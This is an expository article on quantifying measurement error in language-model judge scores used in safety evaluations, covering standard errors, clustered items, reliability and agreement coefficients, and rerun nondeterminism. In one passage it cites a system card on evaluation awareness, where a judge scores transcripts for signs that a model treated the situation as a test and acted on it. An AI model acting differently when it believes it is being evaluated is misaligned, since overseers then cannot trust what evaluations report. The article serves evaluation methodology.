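# Reporting measurement error for language model judge scores in safety evaluations

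## What a judge score measures and where error enters

Developers test a language model for safety by sending it prompts, many of them requests it should refuse, and checking which responses are harmful. People can read a few hundred responses carefully, but testing every new version of a model produces far more, so many evaluators use a second language model, the judge. The judge follows a fixed written instruction to score or classify the tested model's responses. Each test prompt is called an item. The harmful-response rate is the share of responses that the judge classifies as harmful, and reports often give it as a single number, such as 6%.

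A different judge, a reworded instruction or another set of prompts would probably have produced a different score. Educational testers have worked on the equivalent problem with examination marks since the early twentieth century. Their statistics (reliability coefficients, standard errors, and later generalizability theory and item response theory) have begun to appear in work on language model judges. All of them require deciding what counts as repeating the measurement, which is less obvious for a judge and a tested model than for an examiner and a pupil.

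### From a test prompt to a published rate

In a hypothetical set of 400 prompts, one asks how to frighten a former partner into answering messages. The tested model declines, then adds some remarks on what tends to make people reply. The judge, instructed to rate harmfulness from 0 to 10, gives the response a 5. The evaluator counts scores of 6 and above as harmful, and so records this response as harmless. Across the set, 24 responses reach the cut-off, and the evaluator publishes a harmful-response rate of 6%.

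The first source of error is the choice of prompts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a prompt set as a sample from a wider population of harmful goals, which the sample can fail to represent. They reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had classified as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. Full compliance would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

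The score also depends on the configuration of the tested model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model responded undesirably to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It also reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt (standing text that precedes the user's message) improved how the model handled such requests. Each result is correct for the configuration in which it was measured.

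The evaluator must then decide how many responses to draw for each prompt and how to combine them. Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response on each draw. If the evaluator draws 392 responses and counts the prompt as a failure when at least one is harmful, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison between a rate computed this way, with exactly 392 draws, and a rate computed from single draws.

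A judge score depends on which model is the judge, the wording of its prompt, the scale, and the particular run. The reported rate also depends on the cut-off applied to the scores. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes an example from the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge scores test transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and acted on it. Anthropic publishes the share that score 6 or higher, which was 43%, so a transcript that scores 5 counts the same as one that scores 1.

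Some of these choices can vary without changing what the evaluator is trying to measure, such as using another 400 prompts of the same sort, another run, or a faithful paraphrase of the judge's instruction. Others change the quantity itself, such as moving the cut-off, adding a system prompt, or counting the worst of 392 draws. Measurement error statistics apply only to the first group, so for the second the evaluator can only state the choice.

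### Observed score, true score and error

Classical test theory, the oldest formal account of examination marks, starts from one equation:

X = T + E

Here X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define the true score as the average of the observed scores over repetitions of the measurement, and they reject the "platonic" reading, on which it would be the real truth about the thing measured. It follows from the definition that errors average to zero. Under the theory's assumptions errors are also unrelated to true scores, so the variances add: Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E). The reliability coefficient is the share of the observed variance that belongs to true scores:

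reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = 1 − Var(E) / Var(X)

Solving for the spread of the errors gives the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in one observed score:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores across responses. If the judge's scores on the 0 to 10 scale have an SD of 2 and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error of measurement is 2 × √(1 − 0.84) = 0.8 points. A 95% band extends 1.96 times that, or about 1.6 points, on either side of a score. The band for the response that scored 5 therefore runs from 3.4 to 6.6. This range includes the cut-off, so the response could plausibly fall on the other side if the judge scored it again.

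Lee and Harris note that the formula holds strictly only when the repetitions are parallel in a demanding statistical sense, that practitioners routinely ignore this requirement, and that the consequences are relatively unknown. The formula also gives one overall figure for errors that usually vary along the scale, which matters a good deal in safety work. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and found that 94% of the verdicts were "safe". The variance was in the remaining 6%, which were borderline cases where judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. An overall standard error would be too large for the clear refusals and too small for the borderline cases, which decide the rate.

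The phrase "repetitions of the measurement" is even more awkward. Lee and Harris insist that no definition of a repetition is universally correct, so the investigator picks one to suit the intended use of the scores. For the response above, the average might be 5.1 over reruns of the same judge, 5.6 over paraphrases of the instruction, and 6.4 over a range of judges. Each is a true score under a different definition of repetition. None of them has to match the gold label, which is the verdict that evaluators take as correct, usually because human readers agreed on it.

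Judges are easier to retest than pupils because a judge can score the same response again in a fresh session with no memory of the first. A pupil who sits the same test twice remembers the first sitting and gets tired, and the second sitting takes up another afternoon of school time. These problems are one reason testers developed internal-consistency coefficients, which need only a single sitting.

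### One response, an average, a difference

An error of 0.8 points applies to the score of a single response. It matters to someone who wants to pick the dangerous responses out of a set. Readers sometimes mistake it for the error in the set's average score.

With 400 independent items and an SD of 2, the standard error of the mean is SD/√n = 2/√400 = 0.1 points. This SD includes both scoring error and real differences between responses. If the evaluator cared only about these 400 responses, only scoring error would count, and the standard error would be 0.8/√400 = 0.04. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues for the larger figure, treating the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a larger, unseen population. An evaluator wants to know about that population, so the standard error should include the variation that comes from sampling the questions.

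A harmful-response rate is an average of zeros and ones, and its standard error has a simple binomial form:

standard error of a rate = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 24 harmful responses out of 400, p is 0.06 and the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 3.7% to 8.3%. The formula suits only binary verdicts. Miller observed that the technical report on the Llama 3 models also applied it to fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide. The formula is also unreliable for rates near zero, which are common in safety evaluations. With no harmful responses in 400, it gives a standard error of zero, even though the data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75% at 95% confidence. An exact binomial interval is a better choice for rates this low.

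Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the particular questions sampled. Repeating the evaluation on the same items and averaging the results removes only prediction noise. In Miller's example, with binary scores and question difficulty spread evenly, a second answer to every question cuts the variance of the average by a third, and further answers can't bring the total reduction above two thirds.

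The difference between two tested models has its own standard error. If the models answered different sets of items, it is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For two models with rates near 6% on 400 items each, that is about 1.7 points, and a gap below 3.3 points could not be distinguished from noise. If both answered the same items, the evaluator can take the difference item by item. The models tend to fail on the same prompts, and this shared variation cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' verdicts, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.2 points. Wang works through the same steps for a coding test of 164 questions and a model that gets half of them right. The standard error is 4 percentage points for one model and 6 for an unpaired difference, so a gap must reach 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points.

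### Related items

All of these formulas assume that items are independent draws, but items in safety prompt sets often aren't. An evaluator may write 40 harmful requests and produce ten versions of each by paraphrasing it, translating it or changing the surrounding story. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others. If it treated all ten versions of each request alike, the 400 items would provide only as much information as 40 independent ones, and the standard error of a 6% rate would be 3.8 percentage points instead of 1.2.

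Real sets fall somewhere between full independence and full duplication. Clustered standard errors, which Miller took over from the social sciences, find the place from the data:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same group, where sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the overall average. If items in the same group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products in the sum are mostly positive and the error grows. The products cancel out when the items are unrelated, which leaves the ordinary formula.

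Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, where the same school mathematics problems appear in several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so clustering does not always increase the error much. Several responses to one prompt also form a cluster, and an evaluator who treats each response as a new item will report too small an error. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does these clustered and paired calculations from a table of item scores, so evaluators no longer need to do them by hand.

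### Error that averaging does not remove

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. Language model judges often have the same fault. This is systematic error, which pushes scores in the same direction each time, so adding items yields a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Random error pushes scores up on one occasion and down on another, and it averages out as scores accumulate.

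Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured an error of this sort directly. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten elements. Zhu had constructed the answers so that the correct verdict on every element was known. The judge credited 10.4% of the absent elements and missed 0.1% of the present ones. Its totals were 0.46 elements too high on average, and scoring 18,000 similar answers instead of 180 would not reduce that average error.

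Reliability coefficients do not detect bias and can even increase because of it. Suppose a judge gives longer responses higher harm scores regardless of their content. This spreads the scores out in a stable, repeatable way, and the coefficient counts stable spread as true-score variance. Lee and Harris make the general point that bias can damage validity, the degree to which a score measures what it should, without lowering reliability. They add that variation in the bias from case to case would, if anything, raise the coefficient.

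Comparisons between tested models are not safe from it either. Let r be the true harmful-response rate. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags, and specificity the share of truly harmless ones that it passes. Chouldechova and colleagues write the rate that an evaluator should expect to observe as

expected rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Its mistakes are more often false alarms on one system and more often missed harm on the other, so the expected measured rates are 60% and 46% respectively. They also cite a real case in which two judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

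Whether an error is random or systematic depends partly on what the evaluator repeats. If the evaluator uses only one judge and that judge is strict, every score is distorted in the same direction. With five judges, strictness varies from judge to judge, and the average depends less on any one of them. Averaging does not remove an error that all five share. Messing's work concerns the error that varies. In applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than standard errors that also allowed for the choice of judge and wording. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value less often as items were added, because the intervals narrowed around an estimate that still depended on one judge and one instruction.

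### Who is the pupil?

In a school examination, the pupil is measured, the questions make up the test and the examiner is the rater. These roles can be applied to judge scores in two ways, each correct for different research questions. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter uses the obvious mapping, with the tested model as the pupil, the prompts as the questions and the judge as the examiner. Zhu treats a single response as the pupil, the checklist as the test and the judge as the examiner.

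Generalizability theory, an extension of the classical model, distinguishes the object of measurement from its facets. The object is the thing whose differences count as signal. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the item, the judge, the wording of the instruction or the run. If an evaluator wants to find harmful responses, the object is the response, and the tendency of some prompts to draw worse responses than others is part of the signal. If the evaluator wants to choose the safer of two models, the object is the tested model, and differences between prompts are unwanted variation that mostly cancels if both models face the same prompts. Anand (2026) makes this distinction in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, taking the tested system as the object and remarking that work which takes the item as the object answers a question about annotation quality.

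A language model can be the object of measurement in one study and part of the instrument in another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measures models and treats the benchmark and the scaffold (the software around the model) as facets, since its question is whether a model would keep its position if either changed. With five models, it reported a coefficient of 0.251, analogous to a reliability coefficient, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to support a single safety index in a deployment decision. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), the object is a pair of an item and an observation, and the language model is a facet alongside the prompt.

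The effect of judge error also depends on the kind of claim. If a judge is equally strict with every model, its strictness has little effect on the claim that model A is safer than model B, but it directly affects the claim that model A's harmful-response rate is below 1%. Judges are seldom equally strict with every model, however. Anand shows that when a judge favours some tested models over others, adding items does not reduce the resulting error in a comparison, and only adding judges does.

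## What reliability coefficients say about a judge

Evaluators can estimate error only by measuring the same thing more than once. They might ask a checklist of questions about each response, run the judge several times, use several judges, or compare the judge with a person. Each design has its own coefficient, and the best possible value is 1. Papers tend to call any of these coefficients "reliability" or "agreement", so readers can mistake a figure about the checklist for a figure about the judge.

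### Five coefficients and what each counts as error

Suppose a judge answers ten yes-or-no questions about every response and adds up the yeses. KR-20 (Kuder-Richardson formula 20) measures how consistently the ten questions rank the responses:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of questions, pⱼ the share of responses that get a yes on question j, and s² the variance of the totals. If the questions are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the questions' own variances, and the coefficient is zero. If a yes on one question tends to go with a yes on the others, the totals spread out and the coefficient rises. Ten questions that each get a yes half the time have variances that add up to 2.5, so totals with a variance of 5 give 10/9 × (1 − 2.5/5) = 0.56.

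The error in this case is inconsistency across questions within a response. Cronbach's alpha uses the same formula but replaces pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) with ordinary variances, so it can handle questions scored on a scale. Both coefficients can be computed after one judge has scored the material once, without human labels.

Unlike alpha, McDonald's omega does not assume that every question reflects the common trait equally strongly. Each question has a loading λ, the strength of its link to the trait, and an error variance θ. If the errors are unrelated, omega is (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σθ). In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) applied omega to repeated runs instead of questions, so error meant variation between runs. Three small models each picked the best of five responses to each of 55 questions, and repeated this 100 times. At temperature zero, the setting that removes random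 sampling, all runs were identical and omega was 1, regardless of how good the choices were.

On a simpler task, marking answers correct or incorrect, omega was about 0.99, but the accuracy score still varied by up to 1% in either direction between runs. This may be partly because the formula describes the sum of all 100 runs. If every run has the same loading, an omega of 0.99 for 100 runs corresponds to about 0.50 for one run. Evaluators often run a judge only once.

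The intraclass correlation needs several judges who all score the same responses. It divides the variance among responses, judges and a remainder:

intraclass correlation = Var(responses) / (Var(responses) + Var(judges) + Var(remainder))

This is the absolute-agreement form, in which differences in strictness count as error. The consistency form leaves out Var(judges). If one judge gives three responses 2, 4 and 6 and another gives them 4, 6 and 8, the consistency form is 1 and the absolute-agreement form is 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67. With a cut-off of 6, the first judge flags one response and the second flags two, so the choice of form matters. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court rulings, specifies the absolute-agreement form for single ratings. Like the consistency form, an ordinary correlation ignores differences in strictness. Of the 54 judges in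 *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 correlated with human scores at 0.80 or higher, but only 27 also passed a test that used kappa.

Paraphrases of the instruction can replace the judges in this formula. Zhu simulated a judge that always repeats its verdict under the same wording but varies between wordings. Rerunning this judge with the same wording gives a coefficient of 1. When the simulated studies scored 210 responses under three wordings, the coefficient averaged 0.865, but nine in ten studies gave values between 0.667 and 0.988, so three wordings are too few for a precise estimate.

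Cohen's kappa compares two sets of verdicts on the same responses, usually the judge's and a person's:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses the two agree on. The chance term pₑ is the share they would agree on if each kept its own rate of "harmful" verdicts but assigned them at random. Every disagreement counts as error, regardless of which one was wrong.

### The same judge on less varied material

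In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.84, the judge's scores had a true variance of 3.36 and an error variance of 0.64. Suppose the evaluator now removes the clear refusals and blatant cases, so the same judge scores only borderline responses. If the error variance stays at 0.64 and the true variance falls to 0.64, the reliability is 0.64/1.28 = 0.50. The standard error of measurement is 0.8 points in both cases.

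The same drop occurs in examinations. In *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010) simulated 10,000 candidates who sat one examination repeatedly. Marks from two sittings correlated at 0.90. Among the 1,565 candidates who passed the first sitting, marks from the next two sittings correlated at only 0.70, although the standard error barely changed (3.07 against 3.18 percentage points).

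They found the same pattern in real British medical examinations. The second exam paper, open only to people who had passed the first, had a lower average alpha than the first (0.80 against 0.91) but a slightly smaller standard error. The organisers had lengthened it from about 150 questions to about 270, partly because its alpha was repeatedly below the 0.8 that the regulator recommended.

Fixed reliability thresholds are no safer for judges. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty use a rule of thumb that rates reliability below 0.7 as questionable or worse. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a similar threshold to marginal reliability. Zhu objects to this because marginal reliability also depends on how varied the scored samples are.

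In safety evaluations, error variance may also change, since borderline responses are probably harder to score. A low coefficient on borderline responses could come from less spread in true scores, more error, or both. Reporting the standard error of measurement beside the coefficient helps to separate these causes.

### An error-free scorer with a reliability of 0.52

Zhu tested directly whether KR-20 describes the judge. In the experiment with the lenient judge mentioned earlier, each of 15 questions had its own ten-element checklist, and Zhu assembled 210 answers from random selections of the elements. Where an element was missing, the answer often contained a different claim on the same topic, so the judge could not succeed just by recognising the topic. One answer about refrigerators contained five of the ten elements. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly gave no credit for a sentence that got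 the direction of heat flow wrong, but it gave credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned.

The judge returned complete verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the elements. KR-20 was 0.5223 on its verdicts and 0.5231 on the gold verdicts, which contain no errors. With answers to only 13 questions left, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.073 to +0.074, so the judge's errors may have had some effect. Still, a perfect scorer would get a KR-20 of about 0.52 on this material, so improving the judge could not raise it much.

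The figure follows from how Zhu built the answers. Zhu chose the elements at random, so an answer that contained one element was only slightly more likely to contain another. The average correlation between elements was 0.098, which gives a coefficient of 0.52 for ten elements.

The near-perfect match was partly luck. When Zhu added independent errors to the gold verdicts at the judge's measured rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The real judge's errors were clustered, with 46 of the 85 in three questions. This clustering raised the coefficient, because errors that occur together in the same answers make a checklist look more consistent.

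Zhu then simulated answers with different spreads in quality and judges with different error rates. In the table, a spread of 0 means every answer was expected to contain half the elements. A spread of 0.8 means the expected share ranged from 10% to 90%. The other figures are average KR-20 values.

| Spread of the answers | No judge errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
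| 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.007 | −0.011 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.098 | 0.062 | 0.068 | −0.009 |
| 0.4 | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.174 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.451 | 0.325 | 0.168 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.608 | 0.457 | 0.266 |

At the real judge's error rate of 4.72%, KR-20 ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on which answers are chosen. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time on answers with a spread of 0.6 has a KR-20 of 0.451, while a judge that is wrong 20% of the time on more varied answers has a KR-20 of 0.457. An evaluator who sees only the coefficients can't tell which judge is wrong more often.

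### Pass marks and the chance of a correct decision

Many evaluators pass or fail a response based on whether the judge's score reaches a set mark, and they need to know how often that decision is correct. Two statistics from educational testing seem to provide this, since both lie between 0 and 1, take the pass mark into account and need no gold labels.

The dependability index Φ(λ), from generalizability theory, is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark λ:

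Φ(λ) = average squared distance of true scores from λ / average squared distance of observed scores from λ

Suppose every response has a true score 2 points above the mark and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. The index is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80, but if the errors are normally distributed, the judge scores about 98% of the responses on the correct side of the mark.

Livingston-Lewis accuracy is the estimated probability that a pass or fail on the checklist matches the result that a wider domain of possible elements would give. The method treats the checklist as a sample from that domain. If the pass mark is five out of ten, an answer that satisfies 55% of the domain should pass, but it would fail about 26% of the time on ten randomly chosen elements, even with a perfect scorer. That matters if the elements could have been different, but an evaluator checking the judge wants to know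 whether it applied the actual checklist correctly.

Zhu computed both statistics on the judge's verdicts and on the gold verdicts, for four pass marks:

| Pass mark | Judge's accuracy against gold | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), gold | Livingston-Lewis, judge | Livingston-Lewis, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
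| 6 of 10 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

The gold verdicts are correct by construction, so a true measure of accuracy would be 1 in both gold columns. At three of the four pass marks, the Livingston-Lewis estimate is higher for the fallible judge than for the perfect scorer.

Zhu recommends making this comparison routinely, by computing any such statistic on gold labels as well to see what an error-free scorer would get on the same material. The check can prevent a misreading, but it doesn't make the statistic a measure of the judge, because bunched errors can cancel the effect of scattered ones on it. An evaluator who has gold labels can also calculate the judge's accuracy directly, which answers the original question.

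Zhu used only one judge, scored each answer only once, and built the answers from the checklist's own sentences, so the task was closer to spotting a sentence than to deciding whether a response would help someone cause harm. The 30 answers without complete verdicts included every answer to two of the questions. Counting all 30 as wrong decisions lowers the accuracy at a pass mark of five from 0.928 to 0.795. Error rates would probably be different in a real safety test. The conclusion about KR-20 depends less on these details because the formula has no term for the scorer.

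### Agreement with people

Evaluators often validate a judge by reporting how often its verdicts match human ones. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, examined this practice with 21 judges and about 541,000 verdicts. They used three sets of paired responses, none a safety test. On MT-Bench, which records human preferences, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human verdicts and had a kappa of 0.511.

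Norman and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that chance agreement explains the gap between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of about 0.48. MT-Bench has three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie), and they put chance agreement at about one third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.78. The raw figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie, but kappa apparently includes them. With chance at one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement on only 65% of comparisons. If the ties account for that drop from 85%, they explain about 20 points of the gap, and the correction for chance explains the other 17.

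They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* points out that kappa tends to be higher when raters use all the categories about equally often. RewardBench, another of the three sets, has two equally common labels, so kappa should be about twice the agreement minus one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that gives 2 × 0.956 − 1 = 0.91, close to the reported 0.898.

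The audit shows more convincingly how much kappa depends on the material. Kappa for the same 21 judges ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

The audit also shows that a judge can be stable across reruns and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement with itself across reruns, at 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias. The share of its verdicts that favored the response in position A was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

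Human labels contain errors too, and these lower kappa even when the judge is right. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) questions whether human verdicts are sound enough to serve as the standard. It compares several studies that validated judges on the same set of human-rated summaries. One study gave the judge no definition of fluency, another used its own definition, and the rating scales differed from the human raters' scale. Some of the measured disagreement could therefore come from differences in the instructions.

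Replacing people with more model judges does not solve this. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but the pattern of scores the judges shared differed from the human pattern.

### When nearly every response is safe

A well-behaved model refuses almost every harmful request, so one label dominates many safety tests. Evaluators disagree about whether kappa suits such data. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tested responses to users with signs of psychosis, adopted kappa as robust to unequal classes and reported values from 0.56 to 0.75 for three judges. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left kappa out because it can be very low on skewed data even when raw agreement is high.

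A rearranged formula in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) makes the difficulty easier to see:

κ = 1 − (share of verdicts that differ) / (1 − pₑ)

If almost every verdict is "safe", chance agreement pₑ is close to 1 and the denominator is tiny, so a few disagreements lower kappa a great deal. Take a hypothetical judge that flags 90% of truly harmful responses and passes 95% of harmless ones, and compare it with perfect human labels:

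| Share truly harmful | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 0.85 |
| 6% | 94.7% | 85.1% | 0.64 |
| 1% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 0.25 |

The judge's accuracy on each kind of response is the same in every row, but the fall in kappa still matters. When 1% of responses are harmful, about 85% of the responses the judge flags are false alarms, so a person who reads only the flagged responses gets much less from them.

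Real safety judges produce even more extreme figures. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess the same responses in six languages. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient that allows more than two sets of verdicts. On advice in regulated fields and automated decisions, Command-A's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, with an alpha of 0.09. Its verdicts on whether the model had refused matched 99.9% of the time, with an alpha of 0.00. For requests about violence and other overt harms, where refusals were common, its agreement on refusal was lower, at 96.0%, but alpha was 0.91. GPT-4o-mini gave every response in the advice group the same safety verdict, which leaves alpha undefined.

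A low coefficient can also reflect real disagreement. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the six judges on the English advice responses, alpha for safety was −0.04 and raw agreement was only 74%. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges mostly accepted them.

Rarity therefore does not fully excuse a low kappa. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation and −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare types. The paper attributes the negative values largely to rarity. But suppose people flag 4 of 400 responses and the judge also flags 4. If two of the flagged responses are the same, raw agreement is 99% and kappa is 0.49. If none are the same, raw agreement is still 98% but kappa is −0.01. A kappa of zero or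 below means the judge was no more likely to flag a response that people had flagged than any other response. When it is based on only a handful of violations, such a result is weak evidence against the judge, but it gives no reason to trust the judge either.

Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "harmful" verdicts, and it can't exceed 0.5. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* explains the case for AC1, which is that raters may agree on the common label because they correctly recognise it, but kappa treats this agreement as chance.

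In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three people classified 57 clinical trials. On one feature they agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. The paper recommends AC1 in all cases. That would be poor advice for safety judges, because AC1 is 0.98 in the example where the judge and the people flag entirely different responses.

Separate figures for harmful and harmless responses are more informative. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging sensitivity and specificity, neither of which depends on how common harm is. They compared two judges on 1,000 responses with 83 violations. Judge A found 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms; judge B found 47 and raised 69. From their counts, B has the higher kappa (0.42 to 0.38) although it missed more violations, while A has the higher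 balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). Collot and colleagues choose A because it preserves more of the true difference between tested models. An evaluator can also use sensitivity and specificity to correct a measured harmful-response rate.

Estimating sensitivity precisely requires enough harmful examples. With 83 violations, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and with four it would be about 21.

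### Where the question is about the checklist or the material

KR-20 and alpha help someone writing a checklist. If the elements are meant to measure one quality, a low value suggests that they correlate only weakly or that there are too few of them. For K elements with an average correlation of r, the standardised coefficient is Kr/(1 + (K − 1)r), which shows roughly how much a longer list would raise it. At Zhu's correlation of 0.098, ten elements give 0.52, twenty would give about 0.68 and forty about 0.81.

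However, a harm checklist does not have to measure a single quality. Weapon instructions and a defamatory claim about a neighbour are both harmful but would satisfy different elements of the checklist, and a low alpha would not be a reason to remove either element.

A very high reliability coefficient can be a warning that the judge isn't distinguishing between criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found correlations above 0.93 between criteria that judges were supposed to score separately. Five criteria with correlations of 0.93 would have an alpha of 0.985. The judge would look extremely consistent, but it would be giving almost the same overall score five times.

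Livingston-Lewis accuracy suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a pass would hold with a different selection of checklist elements. This is a reasonable concern when the elements cover only some of the ways a response could be harmful. Zhu keeps the statistic for this purpose. It reflects error from the sampling of elements, which makes it misleading about the judge but is the error this evaluator wants to measure.

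A reliability coefficient's dependence on the spread of the material can also be an advantage. An evaluator may want to rank a batch of borderline responses so that people can read the worst ones first. If the reliability on that batch is 0.50, half of the variance in the scores is noise and the ranking will be poor, even if the same judge reached 0.84 on a more varied set. The lower figure is the relevant one for this task, provided the evaluator calculated it on that batch.

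## How much scores change when the same evaluation is run again

A score can change on a rerun because the tested model writes a different response to the same prompt, or because the judge gives a different verdict on the same response. In the earlier example, where a refusal with some added remarks scored 5, the tested model might leave out the remarks on a second run, or the judge might give the same response a 6. The final rate does not show which of these happened. If an evaluator stores the responses and reruns only the judge, any change must come from the judge.

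### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score z for every possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a judge is choosing between two tokens for its verdict, "safe" with a score of 2 and "harmful" with a score of 1. It writes "harmful" 27% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 12% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing at random. Many evaluators therefore set the judge's temperature to zero and expect the same verdict every time.

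Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the model's token scores can still change between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Token scores come from very long sums. Providers process requests from many customers together in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), identified changes in batch size, caused by changes in server load, as the main reason that hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero.

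Running a text in a batch changes a model's token scores by tiny amounts, which matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. Two runs of the text alone matched exactly. In the batch, the top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and in every case the two leading scores had been within 0.05 of each other.

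But one changed token can alter everything the model writes after it. If each token has an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a one-token verdict will rarely change, but a 200-token explanation has about a 32% chance of containing at least one change. On school mathematics problems, with a coarser number format, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of the outputs differed somewhere between the two conditions. A judge that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict therefore has more chances to reach a different verdict.

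They also found that a quick repeatability check can mislead. With 384-token texts, batches of 8 or 16 shifted the scores at about 54% of steps. With 512-token texts, the shift was exactly zero at every batch size they tried, so someone who tested only that length would have concluded that batching made no difference.

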